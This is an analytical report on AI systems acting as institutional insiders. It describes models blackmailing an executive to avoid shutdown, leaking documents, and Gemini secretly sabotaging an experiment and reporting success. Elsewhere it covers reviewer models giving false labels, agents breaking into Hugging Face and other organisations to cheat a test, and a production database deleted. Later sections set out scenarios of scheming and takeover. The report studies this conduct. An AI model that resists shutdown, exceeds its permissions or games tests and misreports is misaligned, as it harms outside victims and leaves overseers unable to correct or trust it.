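The October figures come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks examining AI research at Anthropic. METR concluded that human researchers remain in control and that much of the acceleration comes from them using AI as a research assistant. It also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". METR's conclusion fits the index reasonably well, since most of the work there falls below the level at which Claude leads.

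Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. He also read METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

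METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. This is good evidence that Anthropic isn't the only company using agents internally. But any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, and METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its judgments. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report is little help in ranking them by how much authority they give their agents.

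Outsiders often can't test these models either. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and that OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before release. They expect companies to become less willing to release models that speed up research, because competitors would benefit too. The Indian Express reported that the gains METR described came from unreleased models whose training finished between July and October 2026. This fits Delaney and colleagues' prediction, but the ordinary delay between training a model and releasing it could also explain it.

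Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own employees, Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Until those evaluators publish their findings, the claims about what Claude may do without approval rest mainly on Anthropic's word.

### US military and intelligence agencies

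The Pentagon assigns its computing environments Impact Levels based on how sensitive their data is. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models now run in classified environments at Levels 6 and 7. At Level 5, staff can use GenAI.mil, an AI platform with more than 1.3 million users, to create their own agents and run them on the department's most sensitive unclassified data. The Marine Corps has adopted GenAI.mil as its main AI platform, and the Navy uses it for controlled unclassified information.

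The user count is limited evidence of how much access AI systems hold, because it treats someone who asks a chatbot to shorten a memo the same as someone who builds an agent that searches personnel files all day. The Level 5 permission is better evidence for the premise because it concerns agents and specifies the kind of data they may access.

Pistillo and colleagues cite a report that Anthropic's work with the Pentagon involved fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on the department's data. A model trained this way may retain some of what it learned after an administrator closes its account. The National Security Agency reportedly uses AI models to scan for exploitable weaknesses. This work could give a model the "special understanding" of an institution that official definitions of an insider include.

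How much authority AI systems hold is much less clear. Pistillo and colleagues cite reports of AI identifying and prioritizing targets in real time during live military operations. Their account doesn't establish that any model can order a strike without a person. But a commander with little time may depend on the system's ranking, particularly if no person has examined the targets it ranked lowest.

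In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (2026), Melissa Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, quotes the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis. Ellis said in April 2026 that the agency would have AI co-workers in its analytic platforms within a couple of years. They would "help draft key judgments" and compare drafts with the agency's standards. This is a plan, so it shouldn't count as access that AI systems already hold.

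In Graves's example, an agent prepares a morning brief from classified reports, choosing which ones to include before the analyst reads anything. The analyst has full authority over the final judgment but bases it on evidence the agent chose. Graves compares this to the position of Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who spied for Moscow while heading a section that worked against Soviet spies. Philby stole secrets, but he could also see what his service suspected and what doubts were emerging.

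Her argument is a good reason to distrust a simple test of whether a human signs off, but it doesn't make every summary a transfer of authority. An analyst can notice what a summary omits, but only if they still regularly open the original reports. Graves observes that a company can't recall an intelligence estimate the way it can patch a model. Even after removing the agent, the agency would still have to work out which earlier judgments the agent had influenced.

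All these examples come from the US military and intelligence agencies. They support the premise in some of the US government's most sensitive work, but provide little evidence about civilian ministries or other countries.

### Ordinary firms

Outside the laboratories, agents are most established in software. The Next Web reports that Claude Code alone makes about 2.6 million public commits (saved changes to code) a week on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, or 4.5 percent of the total. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. These numbers are a better measure of how common agents are than of how much they can affect, since a commit might change a hobbyist's game or a program that thousands of companies use.

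Evidence about other work is thinner. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reported that 77 percent of companies' use of Claude was automation, often with the whole task delegated. That is a share of usage, not of companies, and it comes from traffic through Anthropic's API, which firms use to build Claude into their own software. Firms that only want a chatbot have less reason to use the API. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* drew on a late 2025 survey of more than 500 technical leaders, 57 percent of whom used agents for multi-step work. Anthropic sells such agents, and technical leaders probably know more about them than most managers do.

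Anthropic's data also contain the best evidence against the view that AI systems already have broad access. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzed millions of interactions between people and agents. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, software engineering made up nearly half of the agents' tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) through the public API, and other industries had barely started using agents. A bank or hospital that has bought AI software may still give it very little to do.

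In the same study, about 80 percent of tool calls had some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and 73 percent had some form of human involvement, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). Human oversight was therefore usual in early 2026, though more than a quarter of actions went ahead without it. "Some form" is also a loose standard. The figures don't show whether people checked consequential actions more often than harmless ones, which matters more than the overall percentage.

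Many agents work under the permissions of the employee who started them, so each agent can reach only what that employee can. But if a hundred employees in different departments start agents that run on the same model, copies of that model can together reach everything those employees can. For example, a company that separates its payment staff from its auditors may have given both groups the same assistant.

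None of these studies counts agents that can move money without approval, so they don't show how common agents like the payment agent in the opening example are. There are at least documented cases involving changes to live systems, including Claude's work on Anthropic's training cluster and the PocketOS agent that had permission to delete a production database.

Premise 2 therefore holds for access, most clearly in AI laboratories and the US military. The evidence for authority is more mixed. People still direct most of the work, but at Anthropic software already vets far more actions than people could. Slow adoption elsewhere weakens the premise for takeover routes that depend on the whole economy, but much less for those that need only a laboratory.

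| Institution | Access | Authority | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Company codebase; training cluster in at least one incident | Leads 26% of AI research and development under human supervision; none fully autonomous | Anthropic and Mint, with a partly redacted outside review by METR |
| AI developers in general | Often training infrastructure, safety tests, security controls, code and weights | Not specified | Delaney and colleagues |
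| US military | Classified networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7; staff-made agents at Level 5 | Reportedly identifies and prioritizes targets; no evidence given of strikes without human approval | Pistillo and colleagues, from official and press sources |
| CIA (planned) | Analytic platforms | Would help draft key judgments | The deputy director, quoted by Graves |
| Firms that use Claude through its API | Whatever tools the firm connects; nearly half of the activity is software engineering | Some human involvement in 73% of tool calls | Anthropic's data, as reported by The Decoder and gu-log |

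## What AI systems have done with the access they were given

Most writing on AI insiders goes back to an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025, in which models with control of a fictional company's email blackmailed one of its executives. Newer Claude models pass that test. But in 2026 AI agents broke into several real organizations, mostly while trying to do well on a cybersecurity exam.

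### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* put AI models in the role of Alex, an agent that could read all of an invented company's email and send messages without approval. The emails showed that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to shut Alex down that afternoon and install a replacement, and that Kyle was having an affair. Nobody told the models to use the affair, but many threatened to expose it unless Kyle called off the shutdown. In another scenario, Alex worked for a military contractor and received an email, supposedly from a competitor, asking for confidential blueprints.

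Anthropic varied two pressures on the model, a threat of replacement and a conflict of goals. In one such conflict, the model was instructed to serve American interests, and the company in the scenario then moved toward a more global outlook. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers and ran each one 100 times per condition. The results for eight of them are below.

| Model | Blackmail, both pressures | Blackmail, replacement threat only | Leak, goal conflict only |
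|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

Removing the goal conflict greatly reduced blackmail by some models but had little effect on others. GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing altogether, while Claude Opus 4 still did it in 86 percent of runs, even though the emails described its replacement as having the same goals. All 16 models still leaked the blueprints at least some of the time when the company guaranteed that it would not shut them down. With neither a goal conflict nor a threat of shutdown, the only misbehavior was one leak in 100 runs by Llama 4 Maverick.

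Those control runs are probably the most useful part of the study, because they link the misbehavior to particular pressures. Every harmful act used permissions that Alex already had, so a better firewall would not have stopped any of these acts. With both pressures present, Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 percent and its leak rate from 96 to 75 percent when Anthropic told it not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information.

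Anthropic built the scenarios to bring out misbehavior and disclosed how it did so. It wrote the emails so that blackmail looked like the only way to stop the shutdown, since colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and the board was out of reach. It kept rewriting the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. The important emails were also close together, which may have nudged a model to use them all. At the time, Anthropic knew of no real deployment in which a model had done anything like this.

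The 96 percent figure is therefore evidence that safety training in 2025 did not reliably prevent blackmail, not an estimate of how often office agents commit it. The evidence is stronger because most of the other developers' models also blackmailed Kyle, even though Anthropic had tuned the prompts on its own models.

It is hard to know whether the models believed the scenario was real. Anthropic had Opus 4 first decide whether it was in a test, then act. The model blackmailed Kyle in 55 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5 percent of those where it said it was a test. More realistic settings might therefore lead to more misbehavior, if a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its behavior, which Anthropic does not assume.

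### What changed in newer models

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test. According to Anthropic, earlier models failed mainly because nearly all of the alignment training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools, and what the models learned there did not carry over well to work as agents.

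When Anthropic trained a model on examples of an AI resisting temptations like those in its test, the model's rate of misbehavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent. The rate fell to 3 percent when Anthropic rewrote the examples so that the AI also reasoned about its values. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. Because those examples look little like the test, this improvement is more likely to hold in situations Anthropic did not test.

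A good test score can also mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero after Anthropic trained it on invented temptations, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models in unfamiliar situations. Some of its good behavior also depended on recognizing that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of that recognition, its blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 percent, as Lynch, Hughes and colleagues report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. That is still far below Opus 4's rate, so the training probably did more than teach the model to spot a test.

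Graves calls the near-zero rate "the wrong lesson" for an intelligence agency, which needs to know whether a model is doing the job the agency thinks it is doing. A model could fail to do that job without blackmailing anyone. Despite the perfect scores, Anthropic acknowledges that its audits can't yet rule out scenarios in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

### Sabotage, leaks and false labels

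Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran the models in simulated workplaces where another AI model played the human staff. Their work follows up on the 2025 study and involves Anthropic researchers, so it is not an independent replication.

In one scenario, the model was the research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. It had objected to an experiment that it thought would take away another model's ability to withdraw consent, and the project lead had overruled it. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly swapped the experiment's data so that the training had no effect, then reported success. It admitted this only when the lead asked directly whether anyone had made changes.

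Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did so in 200 runs. Several of those ten quite often blocked or altered the work without permission, but they told the team. With only 20 runs per model, a model that never interfered secretly in the test could still do so in as many as about 16 percent of runs. In 12 runs, more than any other model, Gemini also voiced suspicion that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in a real laboratory.

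Leaks were rarer. In a scenario where an AI company was about to publish a misleading safety result, models sent confidential information outside the company in 9 of 260 runs. In a run not counted among the nine, the company's system blocked Claude Opus 4.5's email to outside auditors and did not allow it to post in a channel shared with other companies. The model then gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee who had permission to post there, told her which outside routes were open to her, and helped her word a post.

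In some of the failures, the AI did what its user wanted and harmed someone else. When the founder of a fictional startup asked for help hiding a payment to himself, DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. The tampering harmed the founder's investors.

Lynch and colleagues also tested models as reviewers. Each model read a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction, such as to help maintain a citizen-surveillance system, and had to label it "compliant" or "non-compliant". The correct label was "non-compliant", but the prompt explained that developers would use transcripts with this label to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview falsely chose "compliant" in 86 percent of calls. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that "compliant" transcripts would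 count as bad examples, the rate fell to 17 percent. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74 to 3 percent.

Four models from other companies gave the false label in 1 to 14 percent of calls under the original prompt. The researchers had picked refusals on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so these rates don't mean the other models are more honest reviewers in general. A stricter definition of compliance brought Mythos Preview's rate down to 7 percent, mostly because the model then declined to give any label.

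The Claude reviewers objected to the same things as the Claude model under review, and many of them covered for it. This shows how reviewers can come to share an aim with the agent they check without colluding.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest real incident began with access that OpenAI had granted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company trained and tested agents in isolated compartments and disabled internet access for some tasks. The agents could still fetch software packages from a shared internal server. In May 2026, agents stuck on tasks they had no way to finish began leaving notes for one another on that server. They used shared credentials that OpenAI had issued and exploited no flaw, according to the technical report OpenAI published on August 26.

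By late May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and in late June they gained administrator privileges on the server. OpenAI rebuilt the server after an outage in early July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. By the next day, agents had set up a new message board and reached the internet again.

Between July 10 and 13, AI agents broke into Hugging Face using credentials that some of its users had exposed publicly and previously unknown flaws in its systems. They ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own network, and by July 19 they had full administrator control of a research cluster.

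The agents did all this to cheat on a test called ExploitGym. It has 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, which was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the program did not make the check they were trying to get past.

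The agents were misaligned in that OpenAI wanted them to solve the tasks, but they pursued the score. Harming Hugging Face doesn't seem to have been their goal. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's own analysis, concluded the agent there "wasn't trying to break things".

One agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorization, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI presents this as an example of agents adopting one another's goals. At least one agent refused to take part, according to a passage that a reader quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*.

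Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Readers have only OpenAI's word for the origins in May and June and for most of the later attack on its own cluster, which fall outside those dates.

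The agents' position inside OpenAI seems to have protected them for a while. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the run. They would presumably have treated the same activity from an outsider as a break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

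Although it was outside OpenAI, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days before OpenAI noticed anything unusual that led it to the cause. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they had already been revoked.

### Anthropic's three incidents

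OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Across six of those runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organizations.

Claude had not escaped from anything. Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked it to break into a fictional target. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, the internet connection was live. The three models involved behaved differently once signs appeared that their targets were real:

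- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognized that the system was real, and in all four it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry, where 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. It had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, and then talked itself into believing that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
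- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, and saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also describes both companies' incidents as models sticking to the test they were given. This seems fair for a model that honestly mistakes a real company for a practice target. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going after the mistake had become clear, although in two runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic was also judging its own product, and was still discussing an outside review with METR when it published.

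The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that a much larger search later raised the count to four incidents, all in environments built by the same partner. The low rate suggests that tests rarely go wrong in this way, but it can't be used to estimate the risk in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack anything and the usual safeguards are on.

The victims' defenses were poor. Claude got in by basic means, such as guessing weak passwords, and the two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. The registry's security system, however, automatically removed the malicious software.

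### Smaller cases and a survey

In June 2026, an AI agent researching public spending on medicines got into non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Help Net Security reports that it is not believed to have reached personal medical information. The agent had a legitimate research task but not the government's permission to open those files, so the portal's own defenses were the relevant protection.

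A case involving matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts, comes closer to the blackmail scenario. A volunteer maintainer rejected code submitted by an autonomous agent called MJ Rathbun. Lynch and colleagues describe how the agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. The code stayed out of the project, but the agent was still able to target the maintainer through an ordinary ability to publish text.

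The PocketOS agent that deleted its company's production database is the clearest example of an AI system doing damage using only the permissions it was given, though the deletion seems to have been an honest mistake. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

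In Trellix's survey of 600 security chiefs at companies with more than 1,000 employees, 95 percent said an AI agent or other autonomous system was linked to an insider incident at their company in the past year. Help Net Security cautions that this counts any link, however minor the incident. Since 587 of the 600 companies had an insider incident of some kind, a loose definition of "linked" would be enough to produce the figure. Trellix also sells security products, so it benefits from alarm about such incidents.

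Other answers in the survey are more informative, because security chiefs have less reason to exaggerate their own weaknesses. About 63 percent say they can't see well enough how employees use AI tools, and 79 percent say AI makes insider incidents slower and more complicated to investigate. If they are right, many of them may not know what their AI agents contributed to an incident.

### Whose boundary the agents crossed

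Sorting the cases by the permission behind the harm gives a mixed picture.

| Case | Permission the harm relied on | Boundary crossed | Could better hardening have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail and leaks (simulated) | Reading and sending company email | None | No |
| Gemini's sabotage (simulated) | Editing files in the research workspace | None to keep outsiders out | No |
| OpenAI agents' first message board | Shared credentials for the package server | None | Hardly |
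| OpenAI agents' control of OpenAI servers | The same credentials, as a starting point | OpenAI's internal limits | Yes, inside OpenAI |
| Hugging Face | None from Hugging Face | Hugging Face's | Yes |
| Anthropic's three incidents | None from the victims | The victims' | Yes, probably with basic measures |
| Medicare portal | None from the Australian government | The portal's | Probably |
| Attack on the matplotlib maintainer | Publishing text online | None | No |
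| PocketOS | Running deletion commands | None | No |

The most serious real break-ins all crossed another organization's boundary, which counts against the strong version of the argument, that outside defenses are nearly useless. Good passwords would probably have kept Claude out, and Hugging Face noticed its intruders before OpenAI noticed that its agents had left their compartments. The case for perimeter defense is weaker at OpenAI itself, where the agents started with credentials they were meant to have and got through barriers designed to keep them in.

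Hardening also has limits against systems this capable. At Hugging Face, the agents exploited flaws that nobody had known to fix. Because the agents started inside OpenAI, they had a great deal of computing power, and in the week of the attack about 1,200 of them could pool their discoveries. A stranger with a copy of the model would have had to pay for those resources. Both companies had also switched off safeguards they use on released products, and both say those safeguards would have caught or blocked the behavior.

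The incidents are weak evidence about takeover, because no agent in them is known to have sought lasting control over anything. The agents were trying to get a test score, have code accepted or finish a research task, and once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the runs and quarantined the model's weights. Some agents came closest to what a takeover would need when they dropped their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. A system with long-term goals would do the same, but so would one trying hard to pass a test. An investigator writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence nevertheless called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one.

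These cases also don't show how much of the risk comes from break-ins and how much from misuse of granted permissions. The victim of a break-in may notice and complain, as Hugging Face did, but misuse of granted permissions may leave only a normal-looking log and a report that the work went well, as in Gemini's simulated sabotage. Companies are therefore likely to find and disclose more break-ins than misuse, whatever the true proportions are.

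## How access inside an institution could lead to takeover

If a payment agent diverts money for a month, the bank can switch it off, work out which payments were improper and try to recover them. Misuse of this kind would need four more things to become a takeover. It would need *scale*, either across many institutions or inside a very important one. It would need *persistence*, meaning that the system's influence survives routine model updates and replacements. Many instances would have to *coordinate*, or at least push in the same direction, and there would have to be a *step that people cannot reverse*.

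The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had the beginnings of the first three. They worked together in large numbers and recovered quickly when OpenAI rebuilt their server, but OpenAI could still stop them.

Delegating work to AI systems could be an irreversible step, even without a weapon. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a scenario in which people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI "employees". Anyone who wanted to undo this would have nobody else to do the work, and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop them. A country might survive the lack of alternatives by accepting years of hardship while people relearned the jobs, but recovery is much harder to imagine if the systems also resist.

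Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* describes how an imaginary model called Alex could reach the point where people can no longer correct it. Many copies of Alex advance technology quickly, while people understand less and less of the detail and reward Alex based on whether things broadly seem to be going well. Giving people most of what they want serves almost any goal Alex might have, but only while they can correct it. Its good behavior during that time is therefore weak evidence that it will behave well later.

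### Threats from capability and threats from position

otto.barten and Martin describe two takeover scenarios, one slow and one sudden, that differ in where the danger comes from. It can come from a system's *capability*, meaning what the system can do wherever it runs, or from its *position*, meaning what people have given it control over and what they would lose by removing it. If the same model were running on rented computers without anyone's permission to do anything, any remaining danger would come from capability.

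The threat of a sudden assault comes mostly from an AI's capabilities. otto.barten and Martin imagine an AI system that is superhuman at hacking but only about as good as people at long-term planning. It might attack power grids and banks, try to direct the production of a known pathogen, or blackmail people into helping it. It would aim to cause enough chaos that it could survive and gather resources.

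That is a poor plan for a system that could wait, but otto.barten and Martin give reasons a system might try it anyway. It might expect its developers to delete it, and so prefer bad odds to certain defeat. Its goal might be much smaller than control of the whole world, or it might overestimate its chances. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who has pointed out that a model facing replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of winning.

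Frequent replacement makes takeover from inside an institution harder, because a model that is replaced every few months can't build much of a position there. This matters less if its permissions pass to the next model and it has some influence over the next model's goals. It would be most likely to have that influence in an AI laboratory.

### Inside a laboratory

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) describes a scenario in which an AI company uses its best model to automate its own research, without effective rules for doing so. The company gives the model a broad mission to improve AI research and development. The model first makes training three times cheaper, and the impressed developers give it harder problems, more resources and more autonomy. So far, the model has gained these by being useful, without crossing any boundary.

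The model then runs into obstacles, such as ethics reviews, legal checks and people who argue about its objective. Working quietly around them helps the mission, so training reinforces the habit whenever it succeeds. Eventually the model seeks power and freedom from oversight for their own sake, and conceals this. Stix and colleagues call the covert, strategic pursuit of misaligned goals *scheming*. They draw on the *instrumental convergence* hypothesis that systems with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. This stage requires training that rewards results without tracking how the model achieved them. The model breaks company rules, but not any rule meant to keep outsiders out.

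The AI's job also lets it sabotage safety research that might expose it, weaken the monitoring, and alter the process that trains its successors. An employee working on the same code would have much of the same access, so these steps mainly require that nobody competent checks the AI's work. Other steps in the scenario do break internal limits, such as making hidden copies of itself and hacking its way to full control of the data centers. In the last stage, it covertly controls the company and might use that control to attack critical infrastructure elsewhere. It doesn't have to get past other organizations' defenses until that stage. By then, millions of copies could be working across the company and its partners, and the developers might be unable to take back control.

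Faster research makes all of this harder to catch. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, meaning that a year later the same result needs a third of the computing power. They suppose that an AI system raises this to ninefold. The time *t*, in years, needed to make one old year's progress is then given by

9<sup>*t*</sup> = 3, so *t* = 0.5.

A year's improvement now takes six months, so progress is twice as fast, although Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate. If progress were three times as fast, algorithms would improve 27-fold a year and the same improvement would take four months. In either case, the company has less time to examine each model before using it to develop the next.

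A long plot also gives people more time to discover it. Suppose, for illustration, that the company has a 5 percent chance of noticing each month. A two-year plot would then stay hidden 29 percent of the time, and a three-month plot 86 percent of the time. Working much faster than people therefore helps a system a lot if the chance of discovery grows with time, for example because an audit takes weeks. Speed doesn't help if the risk comes from each harmful act instead. A thousand acts, each with a one in a thousand chance of discovery, would all go unnoticed 37 percent of the time, however quickly they happen.

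Human insiders have sometimes faced a very low monthly risk of being caught. Graves recounts how Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow while working in FBI counterintelligence, and wasn't caught for more than two decades, until the FBI got evidence from a Russian source. But Hanssen was passing on secrets, and secretly redirecting a company's research would probably take many more acts that a colleague could notice.

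To pass its goals on to the next model, a misaligned model would also have to solve the problem its developers failed to solve, which is how to give a new model the goals one has chosen. If it can't, each generation may be misaligned in a different way, and the takeover attempt ends when the company replaces the model. Takeover through an AI laboratory therefore seems to require a model that is much better at alignment research than the people around it and can hide its best results from them, which is far more than ordinary sabotage requires.

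### Inside a government

Graves worries about a government AI system that chooses what analysts read, even if it never touches a weapon or a training run. She illustrates how much that can matter with Israel's intelligence failure before Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, which involved no traitor. Israeli intelligence had reports of the preparations but discounted them because it assumed that Egypt would wait until it had air superiority and that Syria would not fight alone. A model that ranks and summarizes reports could lead officials to discount warnings in the same way by making the contrary evidence look minor. To do this, it needs access to the reports and discretion over what to leave out. Its job includes both, so it crosses no security boundary.

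Graves's argument ends at distorted judgment, and it would need much more to show how that could lead to takeover. Israel's mistake was very damaging, but it was a single mistake, and a commission later worked out what had gone wrong. A takeover would require distortions that, over many decisions, kept favoring the same outcome, such as more authority for AI systems.

The next step would require officials to act on the advice. They might connect the system to more databases, let it draft budgets, or give it a larger part in military planning. Officials could lawfully make these decisions, so again the system would cross no boundary. otto.barten and Martin note that a defensive AI that works like a police force and may act only against crimes could not prevent a takeover in which the attacker never broke a law.

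Taking power permanently would probably still require force or a credible threat of it. Stix and colleagues observe that a traditional coup requires many human conspirators, whereas a small group with very capable AI might manage without them. They count the AI system itself as a possible organizer. Any human conspirator might refuse an order or warn someone, and that protection weakens as AI systems take over their jobs. At this stage the system would cross a constitutional boundary, which firewalls don't protect. But the government would first need to have automated the forces and offices on which a coup depends, which is far more than letting a model rank targets.

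Governments are slow and divided, which makes takeover from inside harder. Departments buy software at different times, guard their own information and often distrust one another, and elections replace officials whom an AI adviser has spent years persuading. A system that misled one agency would meet officials elsewhere with other sources of information and reasons to object. Aldrich Ames, a Soviet spy in the CIA, passed his polygraph tests, but Graves notes that investigators eventually caught him through his finances, source reporting and an interagency inquiry.

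That protection depends on the agencies having separate information. If they all use the same model to read their reports, a second agency may repeat the first one's distorted conclusion. A divided government may also take a long time to agree that a system must be removed, particularly if every department would lose something useful. Slow institutions therefore seem more likely to delay a takeover by this route than to prevent it.

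### Across many firms

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) begins with a story in which no AI system has a hidden plan. Trial and error makes machines very good at goals that are easy to measure, but what people care about is often hard to measure. A police force can lower reported crime by discouraging complaints instead of preventing crime, and a company can raise its profits by manipulating its customers instead of serving them. For a while, people notice such problems and improve the measures. Later, fixing the measures becomes too complicated for people, so they hand that work to AI as well, again judging it by some measure. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

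Every stage of this can happen through competition and plausible-looking measures alone. No system crosses a boundary, because each one does the job its owner rewards it for. People may get richer for years and may never agree that something has gone wrong. Jan Kulveit and colleagues later named this general kind of loss *gradual disempowerment*. It doesn't fit the definition of takeover well, because people lose control of the future but perhaps no AI system gains it. Still, it may matter just as much, and it involves no attacker for a perimeter defense to stop.

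In the second half of the essay, Christiano turns to systems that do seek influence. Training selects for good performance, and a system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well, so training can't easily separate it from one that simply aims to do the job. He doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would by default. More reassuringly, he adds that developers modify successful systems gradually, so a system might learn roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from faking it.

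Early on, these systems gain influence by earning money for their owners and giving sensible advice, without crossing any boundary. Some fail in alarming ways, such as an automated company that takes the money and disappears, and people respond by fixing what failed. Christiano warns that if people are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one serious enough to make them rely less on these systems.

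In Christiano's scenario, people lose control during a shock, perhaps a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. Some automated systems fail, which worsens the shock and causes more systems to fail. He calls this a *correlated automation failure*, and it becomes irreversible if people can no longer recover without the failing systems. He also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order, find that it is ignored, and run into the same problem when they try to respond. Both versions require institutions to have given up the ability to operate without automation.

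Christiano's cascade needs much less agreement among AI systems than a conspiracy does. Systems at thousands of firms seem unlikely to all have the same goals, and two systems that both seek influence are competitors, so either might gain by exposing the other. In the cascade, each system cooperates because existing institutions reward it for doing so. If those institutions start to collapse, all the systems lose that reason at about the same time, much as depositors can start a bank run without a common plan.

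This explains how people might lose control better than it explains how AI systems would keep it. One reader of Christiano's essay argued that his phrasing hides the role of force. By that stage, the reader wrote, any effective army would be robotic, and AI systems that controlled it could keep power even against a united humanity. If people still controlled their armies and power stations, they might rebuild after even a terrible failure. Takeover through firms therefore also requires eventual control of physical force, which most companies' everyday operations would not provide.

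### The race ending of *AI 2027*

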